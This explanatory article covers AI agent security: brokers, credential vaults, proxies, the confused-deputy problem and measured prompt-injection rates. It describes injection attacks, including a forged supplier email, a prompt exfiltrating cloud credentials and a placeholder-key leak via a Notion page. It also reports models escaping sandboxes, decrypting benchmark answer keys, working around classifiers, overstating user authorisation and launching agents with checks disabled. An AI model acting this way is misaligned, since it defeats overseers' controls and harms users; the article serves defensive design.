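# Keeping Capabilities Outside the Model

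## What does it mean to keep a capability outside the model?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. A program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork, and much of that work requires access to accounts, files, passwords or money. One way to prevent misuse of that access is to train the model to behave well, which is the aim of alignment research. Another is to let the model only propose actions, while ordinary software, called a broker, holds the resources and decides whether and how to carry out each proposal. This second approach keeps capabilities outside the model. A capability is the power to affect something in the world through a resource such as a key, an account or a network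 connection.

Suppose a company's assistant reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. It pays about 40 invoices a month, averaging 1,500 euros each, from an account that holds 200,000 euros. In one version, the assistant has the login to the company's bank and makes the transfers itself. In the other, it can only submit a payment request that names a supplier, an invoice and an amount, and a separate program holds the login and decides whether to pay.

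In a normal month the two versions do the same work. They differ in their worst-case damage, which is the most harm the agent could do if every request it made were hostile (engineers often call this the blast radius). With the login, that is at least the full 200,000 euros, or 133 average invoices, possibly in a single transfer. For the version that submits requests, we can't give a figure until we know which requests the separate program will pay. If it pays all of them, the figure is also 200,000 euros.

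### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own." It outputs a structured request with the name of a tool and the values to use, and other code carries out the request. The model receives a description of each tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and calls the program that runs the loop the harness. In its example, the model requests a shell command that prints a project's README file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

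For the invoice assistant, one round looks like this, and a broker can stand at nearly every step:

1. The harness assembles the prompt from the company's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the text of a new email. Software here can already limit which tools the model learns about and which text reaches it.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request, for instance to pay supplier Novak 1,480 euros for invoice 2217. No money has moved.
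3. The harness reads the request. Before anything runs, a broker can compare the actual supplier, amount and invoice number with the company's records, and then pass the request on, refuse it or hold it for a person.
4. The tool's code contacts the bank, for which it needs a credential, a secret such as a password or access token that proves a right to use a service. A broker can add the credential at this point, on the way out, so that neither the model nor the tool's code ever contains it.
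5. The bank receives the instruction and can apply limits of its own, on machines that the company's agent cannot touch.
6. The harness appends the bank's reply to the conversation and calls the model again. A filter on this return path can remove secrets from the reply or label its contents as untrustworthy.

Whoever runs the loop controls where a broker can be placed. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's program usually receives the result only after the operation is complete. The customer can leave these tools off but cannot intervene between a particular request and its execution.

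A capability is outside the model in a useful sense when some component can refuse the model's request to use it and the model can't bypass that component. It isn't enough that the model only produces text, because that is true of every agent, including dangerous ones. Suppose a harness runs any command the model writes, under the account of a user whose files include a bank password. The model still only produces text, but it has, in effect, access to everything that user has, including the password.

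### Ability, custody and authorisation

AI researchers mostly use the word "capability" for what a model is skilled at. This section calls that skill "ability" and uses "capability" for what a model can actually do with the access it has. A model may know how bank transfers work and write a faultless payment instruction, but it can't move money without access to an account. A much weaker model with the login can empty the account by misreading a decimal point. Taking the login away from an assistant doesn't reduce its ability, so it can still read an invoice in Czech, spot a duplicate and work out what the company owes. Ability still matters when the restrictions on a model's access have a flaw, because a more able model is more likely to find it.

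Keeping a capability outside the model involves two separate jobs, and engineers often do one and believe they have done both. The first is custody, which means keeping a credential where neither the model nor the code it writes can read it. The second is authorisation, which means deciding whether a particular requested action may go ahead.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters who holds a credential. An ordinary API key, the password-like string that a program presents to an online service, is a bearer secret, which means that anyone who has it can use it. The service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one, or from a thief with a copy. If the invoice assistant holds the login and an attacker gets it to reveal the password, the attacker can use that password from anywhere until somebody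 changes it. If only the broker holds the login, the attacker has to work through the assistant, one request at a time, and loses all access once the company switches the assistant off.

A system can keep a key away from the model and still use it to carry out a request it should have refused. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools to offer the model. None of them, by default, checks the specific values in a request against a policy before running it, so a developer who relies on the defaults lets the model authorize its own requests to those tools. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed output to simulate a compromised model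 asking LangChain to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change because the account number had the right format. The same request failed when a separate check compared the number with a list of verified accounts. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic makes no claim about what Stripe's own servers may do.

Many online services issue access tokens with limited scope in place of passwords, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a permission called "email.send", which doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. An agent with a valid token can therefore still send someone a message it shouldn't.

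The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the company adds an approval step, in which a program compares each payment request with the purchase orders, but leaves the bank password in a settings file that the assistant's code can open. However good the approval rules are, a hostile request can bypass them because the code can log in to the bank directly.

### Walls, doors and guards

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described protection as a wall around each valuable object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In this picture, custody is the wall and authorisation is the guard. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these principles recur throughout the design of agents.

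Least privilege means giving every program and user only the powers the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when nobody is malicious. It also reduces the number of programs that someone must examine after a misuse. The invoice assistant only has to propose payments for existing invoices, but its login also lets it add new payees, change the password and download five years of bank statements. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes, nobody fixes the sequence of an agent's tool calls in advance; it emerges while the model works, from a context that includes documents and messages of doubtful origin. A designer therefore has to guess which powers a task will need, and can easily grant too many.

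Complete mediation requires a permission check on every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well, and they distrusted schemes that save time by reusing an earlier result, because permissions may have changed since. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so a company told that "the agent runs in a sandbox" can't assume that those tools are restricted.

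Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and this is the hard part with agents. A harness can verify with certainty that a request came from the model, but it has no equally certain way to determine whose words led the model to make it.

Under the third principle, fail-safe defaults, a designer lists what the agent may do, and the system refuses everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to detect. Users quickly complain when a legitimate action is refused, but nobody notices when someone forgets to forbid a harmful one, because the system still works smoothly. Mellafe Zuvic found an example while building a payment check. An early prototype let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN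 is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above a ceiling does not refuse NaN. The corrected rule allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so it refuses NaN.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw these principles more as warnings than as laws. A design that breaks one of them may be fine, but someone should be able to explain why.

### The confused deputy

Around 1977, a company called Tymshare sold time on its computers and offered customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this compiler destroyed the company's billing records. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics about use of the programming language in a file called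 (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", the right to write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the billing file, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

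Every check had worked as designed. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. Refusing files outside the user's own directory would have blocked legitimate uses. Refusing files in SYSX would have blocked people with proper access to SYSX, and in any case the name did not exist when programmers wrote the compiler's output code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, including any added later. The engineers introduced a way for the compiler to "switch hats", declaring whether it was acting on its own licence or the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the rule for whether a program could open a file eventually grew to fourteen logical operators.

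Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them separate. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program names a file, and the system grants or refuses access based on the account the program runs under. Most everyday computing works this way, which is why a program a person starts can usually open all of that person's files.

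The alternative is a capability token, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this a capability and describes it as an "unforgeable ticket". Under Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it, so typing the file's name would not cause the compiler to write there.

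An assistant that reads strangers' email under its user's account is in the compiler's position. It has the company's authority but takes in text from people who have none. If someone emails that a supplier's bank details have changed and the assistant acts on it, the bank receives a correctly authenticated instruction from its customer. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes the result as the old confused-deputy problem, which an attacker can now exploit through the content the agent has to read to do its job.

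*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent uses a resource and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent that can open it to show everyone's salaries. The invoice case does not quite fit, because the company that uses the assistant has every right to spend its own money. The party without that right is whoever wrote the email. To cover this case, the user in (user, resource) would have to be replaced by whoever's words caused the action, and the harness cannot determine who that is.

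The assistant is easier to confuse than the compiler. Tymshare's user could supply only a file name, and the compiler never mistook that name for part of its own program. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will fully fix this. He says designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He favours a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

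The rule is simple to apply to the invoices. A supplier may ask for payment but not make a transfer, so an assistant that can only submit payment requests has about the same power as the people whose emails it reads.

Capability tokens help here less than they would have helped Tymshare. The compiler's code would always have used the user's token for debugging output and its own for statistics, but there is no guarantee which token a model will use for what. Miller and colleagues already warned that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but doesn't prevent it, since a deputy that tries every capability it holds until one works can still be manipulated. The scope of each token therefore matters a great deal. A token to pay anyone up to the balance of the account gives effectively the same power as the bank login. If the token only allows paying invoice 2217, at most 1,480 euros,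 to the account on file, a forged email can do little harm. Even narrow tokens don't stop every leak. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that no check on authority alone, without regard to the content and quantity of what passes, can prevent information from leaking to a destination that the agent may legitimately write to and outsiders can observe, as when an assistant that is allowed to email suppliers sends them confidential information.

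### Steered and misaligned models

In all these cases, someone else's input has directed the model, though its own aims may be sound. Such a model is steered. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, with no attacker involved.

The broker can receive the same request whether an injected email or a fault in the model caused it. Mellafe Zuvic makes this point about models with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants before the model is deployed and later triggers with a phrase. A request to change the payout account contains the same account number and fails the same comparison in either case. The argument extends to a model that went wrong in training without an attacker's involvement, because the comparison doesn't depend on why the model made the request.

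This difference affects which other defences work. Against a steered model, a designer can base restrictions on where text comes from, for example by keeping strangers' emails away from the component that makes payment requests, or by withdrawing powers once the model has read something untrustworthy. These measures rely on the model being sound when nobody interferes with it. With a misaligned model, there is no hostile text to trace, and a request the model makes after reading only the company's own instructions may be as bad as any other.

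A hijacker and a misaligned assistant also differ in their goals. Someone who hijacks the invoice assistant most likely wants money in their own account, and a broker that pays only known suppliers removes most of that reward. A misaligned assistant's goal is harder to predict, and it could use any of about 40 legitimate payment requests a month to pursue it.

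## Why not rely on training the model to use its powers well?

Developers have made language models much harder to misdirect, and a company that trusts its model could give it the bank login directly instead of using a broker. Whether that is wise depends on how often the model still fails and how much damage a failure can do.

### Chance of failure and size of damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of how the company restricts its own agents, splits the risk of using an agent into the chance of failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, but the possible damage keeps growing because models become more able and companies give them more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services.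 That level of access is now routine, and Anthropic's developers get more done.

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to multiply the chance of failure by the damage it would do. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks the invoice assistant and empties an account holding 200,000 euros. The expected loss is 2,000 euros a year. A better-trained model then cuts the chance to 0.1%, so the company feels safe connecting the assistant to an account that holds 2 million euros. The expected loss is still 2,000 euros a year, but the worst case is ten times larger, and a company that could absorb the loss of 200,000 euros might not survive the loss of 2 million. A broker can cap the damage even if the company has badly misjudged the chance of failure.

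According to Anthropic, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Without any attacker involved, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Such behaviour can also harm outsiders. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that, during a July safety evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub, conduct that Anthropic described as severe.

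### How often do model-level defences fail?

Besides training, developers use standing instructions and classifiers (models that judge a piece of text or a proposed action). All of these methods change what an agent tends to do but leave it able to do otherwise, so each has a failure rate.

Anthropic reports that in a prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.7 by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The classifier misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted without anyone maliciously asking it to, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Auto mode has since become the default in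 Claude Code.

Later results are mostly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives figures for that model and for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model. Gray Swan ran all the tests in the table but did not use the same set of attacks each time, so small differences between rows mean little.

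| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | – | – | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – | Anthropic |

A model's measured failure rate depends a good deal on the test. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The September figure for the same model is 4.8%, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The rate varies more between suppliers. On the September test, the best model from any other developer failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The rate also varies with the kind of attack. TechRepublic's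 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly through the chat and 3.77% of the time when it was hidden in content that an agent processed.

A fixed collection of known attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, since real attackers adjust to their target. Anthropic therefore used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains and runs on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. A new, stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. With probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the rate was 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because a real attacker seldom knows the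 target system in advance and risks detection with every attempt.

When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the run without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier had already sorted the requests and may have left it the weaker attacks. But the result shows that a safeguard meant to prevent misuse by users can expose them to attacks, so a customer's risk depends on the models and safeguards together.

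### What 0.1% means over 10,000 attempts

If each of an attacker's 10,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The chance of at least one success passes one half after 693 attempts.

If a company's assistant holds the bank login, one successful attack is enough to lose the 200,000 euros. If a broker instead pays only genuine invoices, once each, to accounts already on file, ten successful attacks might make the company pay ten bills early. An outsider would still receive nothing, as long as the records are right.

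Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, and results from an earlier version of Shade show how large a one. With probes on, that version succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, a scenario would have had a 1.6% chance of surviving all 200 attempts, and we would expect at most one of the 40 scenarios to survive. In fact, 22 survived, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others and successes cluster in those.

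Bunched successes can help or hurt a company. A company whose assistant does a job like one of the 22 might see 10,000 attempts fail. But copies of a model share their weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it. Anthropic points out that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it. If the average chance of success is 0.1%, the expected number of successes in 10,000 attempts is still 10, but they may all come at about the same time. Attackers also learn from failure, so the hundredth attempt may be better than the first.

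A misaligned model may not have a fixed failure rate, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it believes the consequences are real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, evidence from the model's internal workings suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The audits examined general conduct, not resistance to prompt injection, but they are a reason for caution about applying any laboratory failure rate to real use.

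Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem. In internal use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, it started further agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs (100 per million), but the count includes only what the monitors noticed. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal.

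### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee was fooled and ran it. When the team repeated the prompt, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

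That is a 96% failure rate for one carefully written prompt, so it isn't comparable to the 0.1%. Most of the usual defences look for a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, such as when a user asks for a summary of some emails and the agent starts forwarding them to a stranger. Here the user had pasted in the instruction to send the file, so the action matched the request and even a perfect mismatch detector would have found nothing wrong.

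A developer could instead train the model to be suspicious of the action itself, whoever asks for it, which would help in blatant cases. But programmers have legitimate reasons to move credentials between machines, and the model may be unable to tell who owns the destination address. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Because the employee was presumably entitled to read the file, this case falls outside the formal definition of a confused deputy, as the forged supplier email did.

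Anthropic concluded that only limits around the agent would have worked: file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach, and egress control, which enforces rules outside the agent's code on what data may leave and where it may go. Neither depends on anyone's intentions. When the team later shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack too, so the team added a marker to the thread to reveal whether any agent had picked it up.

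### An older argument in AI safety

The choice between limiting a system and improving its aims is older than language-model agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to control an AI far more intelligent than people: capability control, which restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Training a model to behave well is a form of motivation selection. Capability control includes "boxing", which closes the system's channels to the outside world, and "stunting", which restricts its intelligence or its information. A broker that holds the bank login is a mild kind of boxing.

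Bostrom thought capability control was at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. People will want to use a powerful system, which means letting it affect the world, and a clever enough one might persuade its keepers to release it. He argued that in the long run its motives have to be right.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. They argue that even if the first AGI is kept in an impenetrable box, the knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release another. Released systems will be able to find weaknesses in other computers and invent attacks on them. The rules those computers enforce will then have to restrain the AGI, and those rules are only as reliable as the operating systems and hardware beneath them. They conclude that a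 world safe against AGI must already be safe against cyber attack. They add that most of the necessary techniques, including security based on capability tokens, date from the 1960s and 1970s, and that the main obstacle is the cost of rebuilding existing software on top of them.

Peterson and colleagues also disagree with Bostrom about how much safety should depend on getting an AI's goals right. To give a system the right goals, its designers must first settle what people want or ought to want, and philosophers have disagreed about that for thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues would rather avoid the worst outcomes than aim for the best one. They compare this with the United States constitution, whose framers, they say, tried mainly to prevent tyranny and divided power among bodies that would check one another. Capping the damage an agent can do applies the same reasoning on a small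 scale. Even without a complete theory of good bookkeeping, the company can decide that no email should be able to empty its account.

Peterson and colleagues' boldest claim is that formal security doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. If a mathematical proof shows that a program never releases a key, a cleverer attacker can't make it do so, just as nobody can find an even prime number greater than two. Their example is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which such a proof exists. The claim is sound within the limits of the proof. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, which they acknowledge may be false, and it covers only the properties that somebody stated. For example, a proof that a broker follows its payment rules doesn't show that the rules are good.

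Such a proof also doesn't cover the people who run the system. Bostrom worries that an AI might talk its keepers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues reply that such gullibility doesn't seem plausible to them, though they can't rule it out. The February exercise counts somewhat against their view, because a single ordinary-looking email was enough to trick an employee into running a prompt. However, the trickster was a person, and the employee didn't knowingly release anything.

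Eric Drexler, an engineer whose earlier work Peterson and colleagues draw on, applied similar thinking to language models in 2023. He proposed role architectures, in which different components propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out and revise them as results come in. People use the evaluations to make the important choices. Each component gets a short, well-defined task with specified inputs and a limited range of actions. Because each step has limited stakes and others can review it, the models need only do roughly what people want most of the time. One model can often fill several roles with different prompts, so separating the roles takes few extra resources.

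For the invoices, one component would read the emails and propose payments, another would compare them with the purchase orders, a person would decide the unusual cases, and a program with the login would make the payments. Drexler accepts that people may not be able to follow everything the planning components send each other. But people can check the resulting plan, because it has to name concrete actions, such as paying a specific amount to a specific supplier.

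The division of roles protects the company only if software enforces it. If the component that reads emails can also access the bank, assigning it only to read emails won't prevent it from using that access. If the same model both proposes and evaluates actions, it may make the same mistake twice, especially when both roles read the same hostile email. An evaluator built from a language model is another model-level defence with its own failure rate.

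### Judgement inside the limits

Suppose Novak, the supplier, bills the company for a repair it never finished. The supplier is genuine, the amount matches the purchase order, and the account number is the one on file, so the broker pays. To notice the problem, someone has to connect the invoice with a complaint that the site manager emailed last week. The model or a person might do that, but the broker's comparison can't. The company could require a signed completion note before each payment, but then someone has to judge whether to believe the note.

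Many requests are right in some circumstances and wrong in others, and a broker without information about the circumstances must either always allow them or always refuse them. Refusing them blocks useful work, but allowing them leaves the outcome to the model's judgement, so training is still necessary to guard against both honest mistakes and a misaligned model that does harm entirely through permitted actions.

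Advocates of outside limits mostly agree that these limits are not enough on their own. Peterson and colleagues write that computer security "taken alone" misses some of the ways an agent can harm the person it works for, such as by misbehaving when it stands to gain. They would restrict the agent's actions, but also select it carefully, inspect its internal workings, make clear requests, and use incentives and monitoring, so that each measure makes up for weaknesses in the others. Drexler considers better training fundamental because components with narrow roles still have to perform them reasonably well.

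Anthropic recommends designing containment before steering the model's behaviour. Where outside limits are unavailable, it says model-level defences have to compensate, and it built auto mode for that situation. At the reported rate, the classifier stops about 830 of every 1,000 overeager actions by a coding agent and lets 170 through. A sandbox that exposes only one project folder confines the damage from those 170 to that folder, where they can still delete a week's work. To reduce the number of overeager actions the agent attempts, the developer needs a model with better judgement.

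## How can an agent use a key it never sees?

If the invoice assistant only has to make payments, one separate program can hold the bank login and make them. Many agents do less predictable work. They write code and run it in a sandbox, and that code may call a dozen online services, each of which requires a credential with every request. If the credentials are in the sandbox, any code there can read them, including code the model wrote because of instructions injected through an email.

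Something outside the sandbox has to add the credential. Developers do this in three main ways. They can build the credential into a resource, such as a code repository, when they create the sandbox. They can keep it in a vault and have a proxy (a program that passes requests on) fetch it for each call. Or they can put a placeholder in the sandbox and replace it with the real key as a request leaves.

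### Moving the harness out of the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes how the company rebuilt Managed Agents, its service for running other companies' agents. In the first version, a single container (a packaged environment for running software) held the harness, the session log, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

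Narrowing a token's permissions, which Anthropic calls an obvious remedy, requires guessing what Claude can't do with the limited token, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve. Anthropic instead split the system into three separate parts: the model and its harness, the sandbox, and the session log, which records everything that has happened. The harness uses the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox crashes, Claude receives an error message and can request a new one. If the harness crashes, a new harness reads the log and continues from the last event.

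The split also made the service faster. The median time to first token, or how long a session waits for the model to start responding, fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which measures the slowest sessions, fell by more than 90%. Previously, every session had to wait while its container started and copied the repository, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the model can start at once, and only sessions that need a container get one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the container starts up while Claude is reasoning. The slowest sessions probably gained most because they had the slowest containers. The speedup comes from moving the harness, so a company that only adds a vault to an existing agent shouldn't expect the same gain.

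### A credential built into a repository

Programmers use Git to track versions of their code and GitHub to store and share it. When creating a session in Managed Agents, a developer supplies a repository's address and a GitHub token. As the sandbox starts, Anthropic's software uses the token to copy the repository and connects the copy to GitHub. The model sees the copy as a folder of files and can run the usual Git commands to fetch changes or send its own, but it never handles the token.

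What a thief could steal depends on where the token is stored. Git can save a token as part of the repository's web address, in a plain text file inside the folder, where any code in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic states that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox. A developer reference called *Managed Agents*, in a copy on a third-party site, describes a Git proxy that would keep them out of reach. The proxy runs on Anthropic's side, holds the token, and adds it to requests after they leave the container. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes the same arrangement for a related product. With such a proxy, a thief who controls the sandbox can copy the code and send changes to the repository during the session, but has no token to use later or elsewhere.

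This matters because tokens often allow more than the job requires. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* lists the same permission for copying a private repository as for proposing changes to one. So an agent that only needs to read code may be using a token that can also change it. GitHub also offers finer-grained tokens that separate read access from write access.

### A vault and a proxy

Most other services have nothing like a repository to attach a token to. Managed Agents connects to many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. Suppose an agent posts a daily summary to a company's Slack:

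1. A user gives the agent access through OAuth, a standard by which a service issues access tokens in place of a password. The developer stores the resulting token in a vault.
2. The model requests the Slack tool and supplies the text of the message. The request contains no credential.
3. The harness sends the request to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the Slack credential in the vault, calls Slack, and returns the result.

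The vault holds the secret, and the proxy handles it briefly. The harness never has it, so an attacker would gain nothing by taking over the sandbox and little by taking over the harness. An attacker who controlled the harness could presumably use the session token to make calls through the proxy, but couldn't call Slack directly.

### A placeholder that the proxy replaces

Many command-line programs can't use this arrangement. They read the key from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts, and may not run without one. In June 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a way to support them. The variable in the sandbox holds only a placeholder. A program that calls the note-taking service Notion, for example, puts the placeholder in its request where the key should be. As the request leaves the sandbox, a proxy checks that it is going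 to Notion and replaces the placeholder with the real key.

OpenAI offers the same arrangement for sandboxes that it hosts, where printing the variable shows only the placeholder. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a version for Google's Gemini agents in which the variable contains the word "dummy". Docker's version, for agents on a user's own computer, keeps the real secrets in the operating system's keychain. A thief who copies the placeholder can't use it, because no service accepts it.

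Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains two settings that this protection depends on. The first is the list of hosts that may receive the real key. If a developer leaves this list unrestricted, an attacker can obtain the key by getting the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's own server. The second setting determines which parts of a request the proxy changes. Most services read the key from a header, a labelled line that precedes the content. If the proxy also replaces placeholders in the content, instructions injected into a document could lead the agent to create a Notion page containing the value of the key variable. The agent would write the placeholder, the proxy would replace it with the real key because Notion is an approved host, and the agent could then read the key from the page.

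Anthropic describes the header-only setting as narrower, but the proxy changes both parts by default. This is the reverse of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Placeholders also don't work for every service. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires a signature that the client computes from the key and the request, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. For such cases, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the whole operation, much as the payment program does for the invoice assistant. Some clients exchange a key for a temporary session token. The proxy replaces the placeholder in the outgoing request, but the token comes back unprotected into the sandbox, where an attacker can steal it. Anthropic recommends making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token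 in the vault.

If a company suspects that a key was stolen, it has to remove the key from the vault, cancel the token with the service that issued it, and stop any running session. OpenAI warns that removing the key does not do the other two.

### A small test of one vault

A developer can check some of these protections by running code in the sandbox and looking for the key. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues at Corvic AI did this in September with their company's product, Corvic Security Vault (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). In this system, the agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and software outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests for that connector's address.

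Two experiments used connectors, one to GitHub and one to FRED, an economic data service. Together they included 16 probes, each with an expected result fixed in advance. Some probes searched for credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the headers of a request the code had prepared. Two others tried to get credentials from the internal addresses where cloud machines can often obtain them, and both timed out.

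As a positive control, the code had to reach GitHub, which identified the account although the code contained no key. Without this control, a sandbox with no network connection would have looked just as secure. For the negative controls, the code called services that send back whatever they receive, and the echoed requests contained no credential. The code also called an unrelated OpenAI service that requires its own key, and OpenAI refused the call because authentication was missing.

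All 16 probes produced the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector didn't work. Corvic's software was set to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address, so FRED refused the request. The mistake exposed no credential, and Kenney and colleagues scored function separately from security, so it didn't lower the security score. But the failure weakens the FRED experiment, because a key that the software failed to attach correctly anywhere would also be absent from the echoed requests. Only the GitHub experiment shows a working key reaching the right service and not the others.

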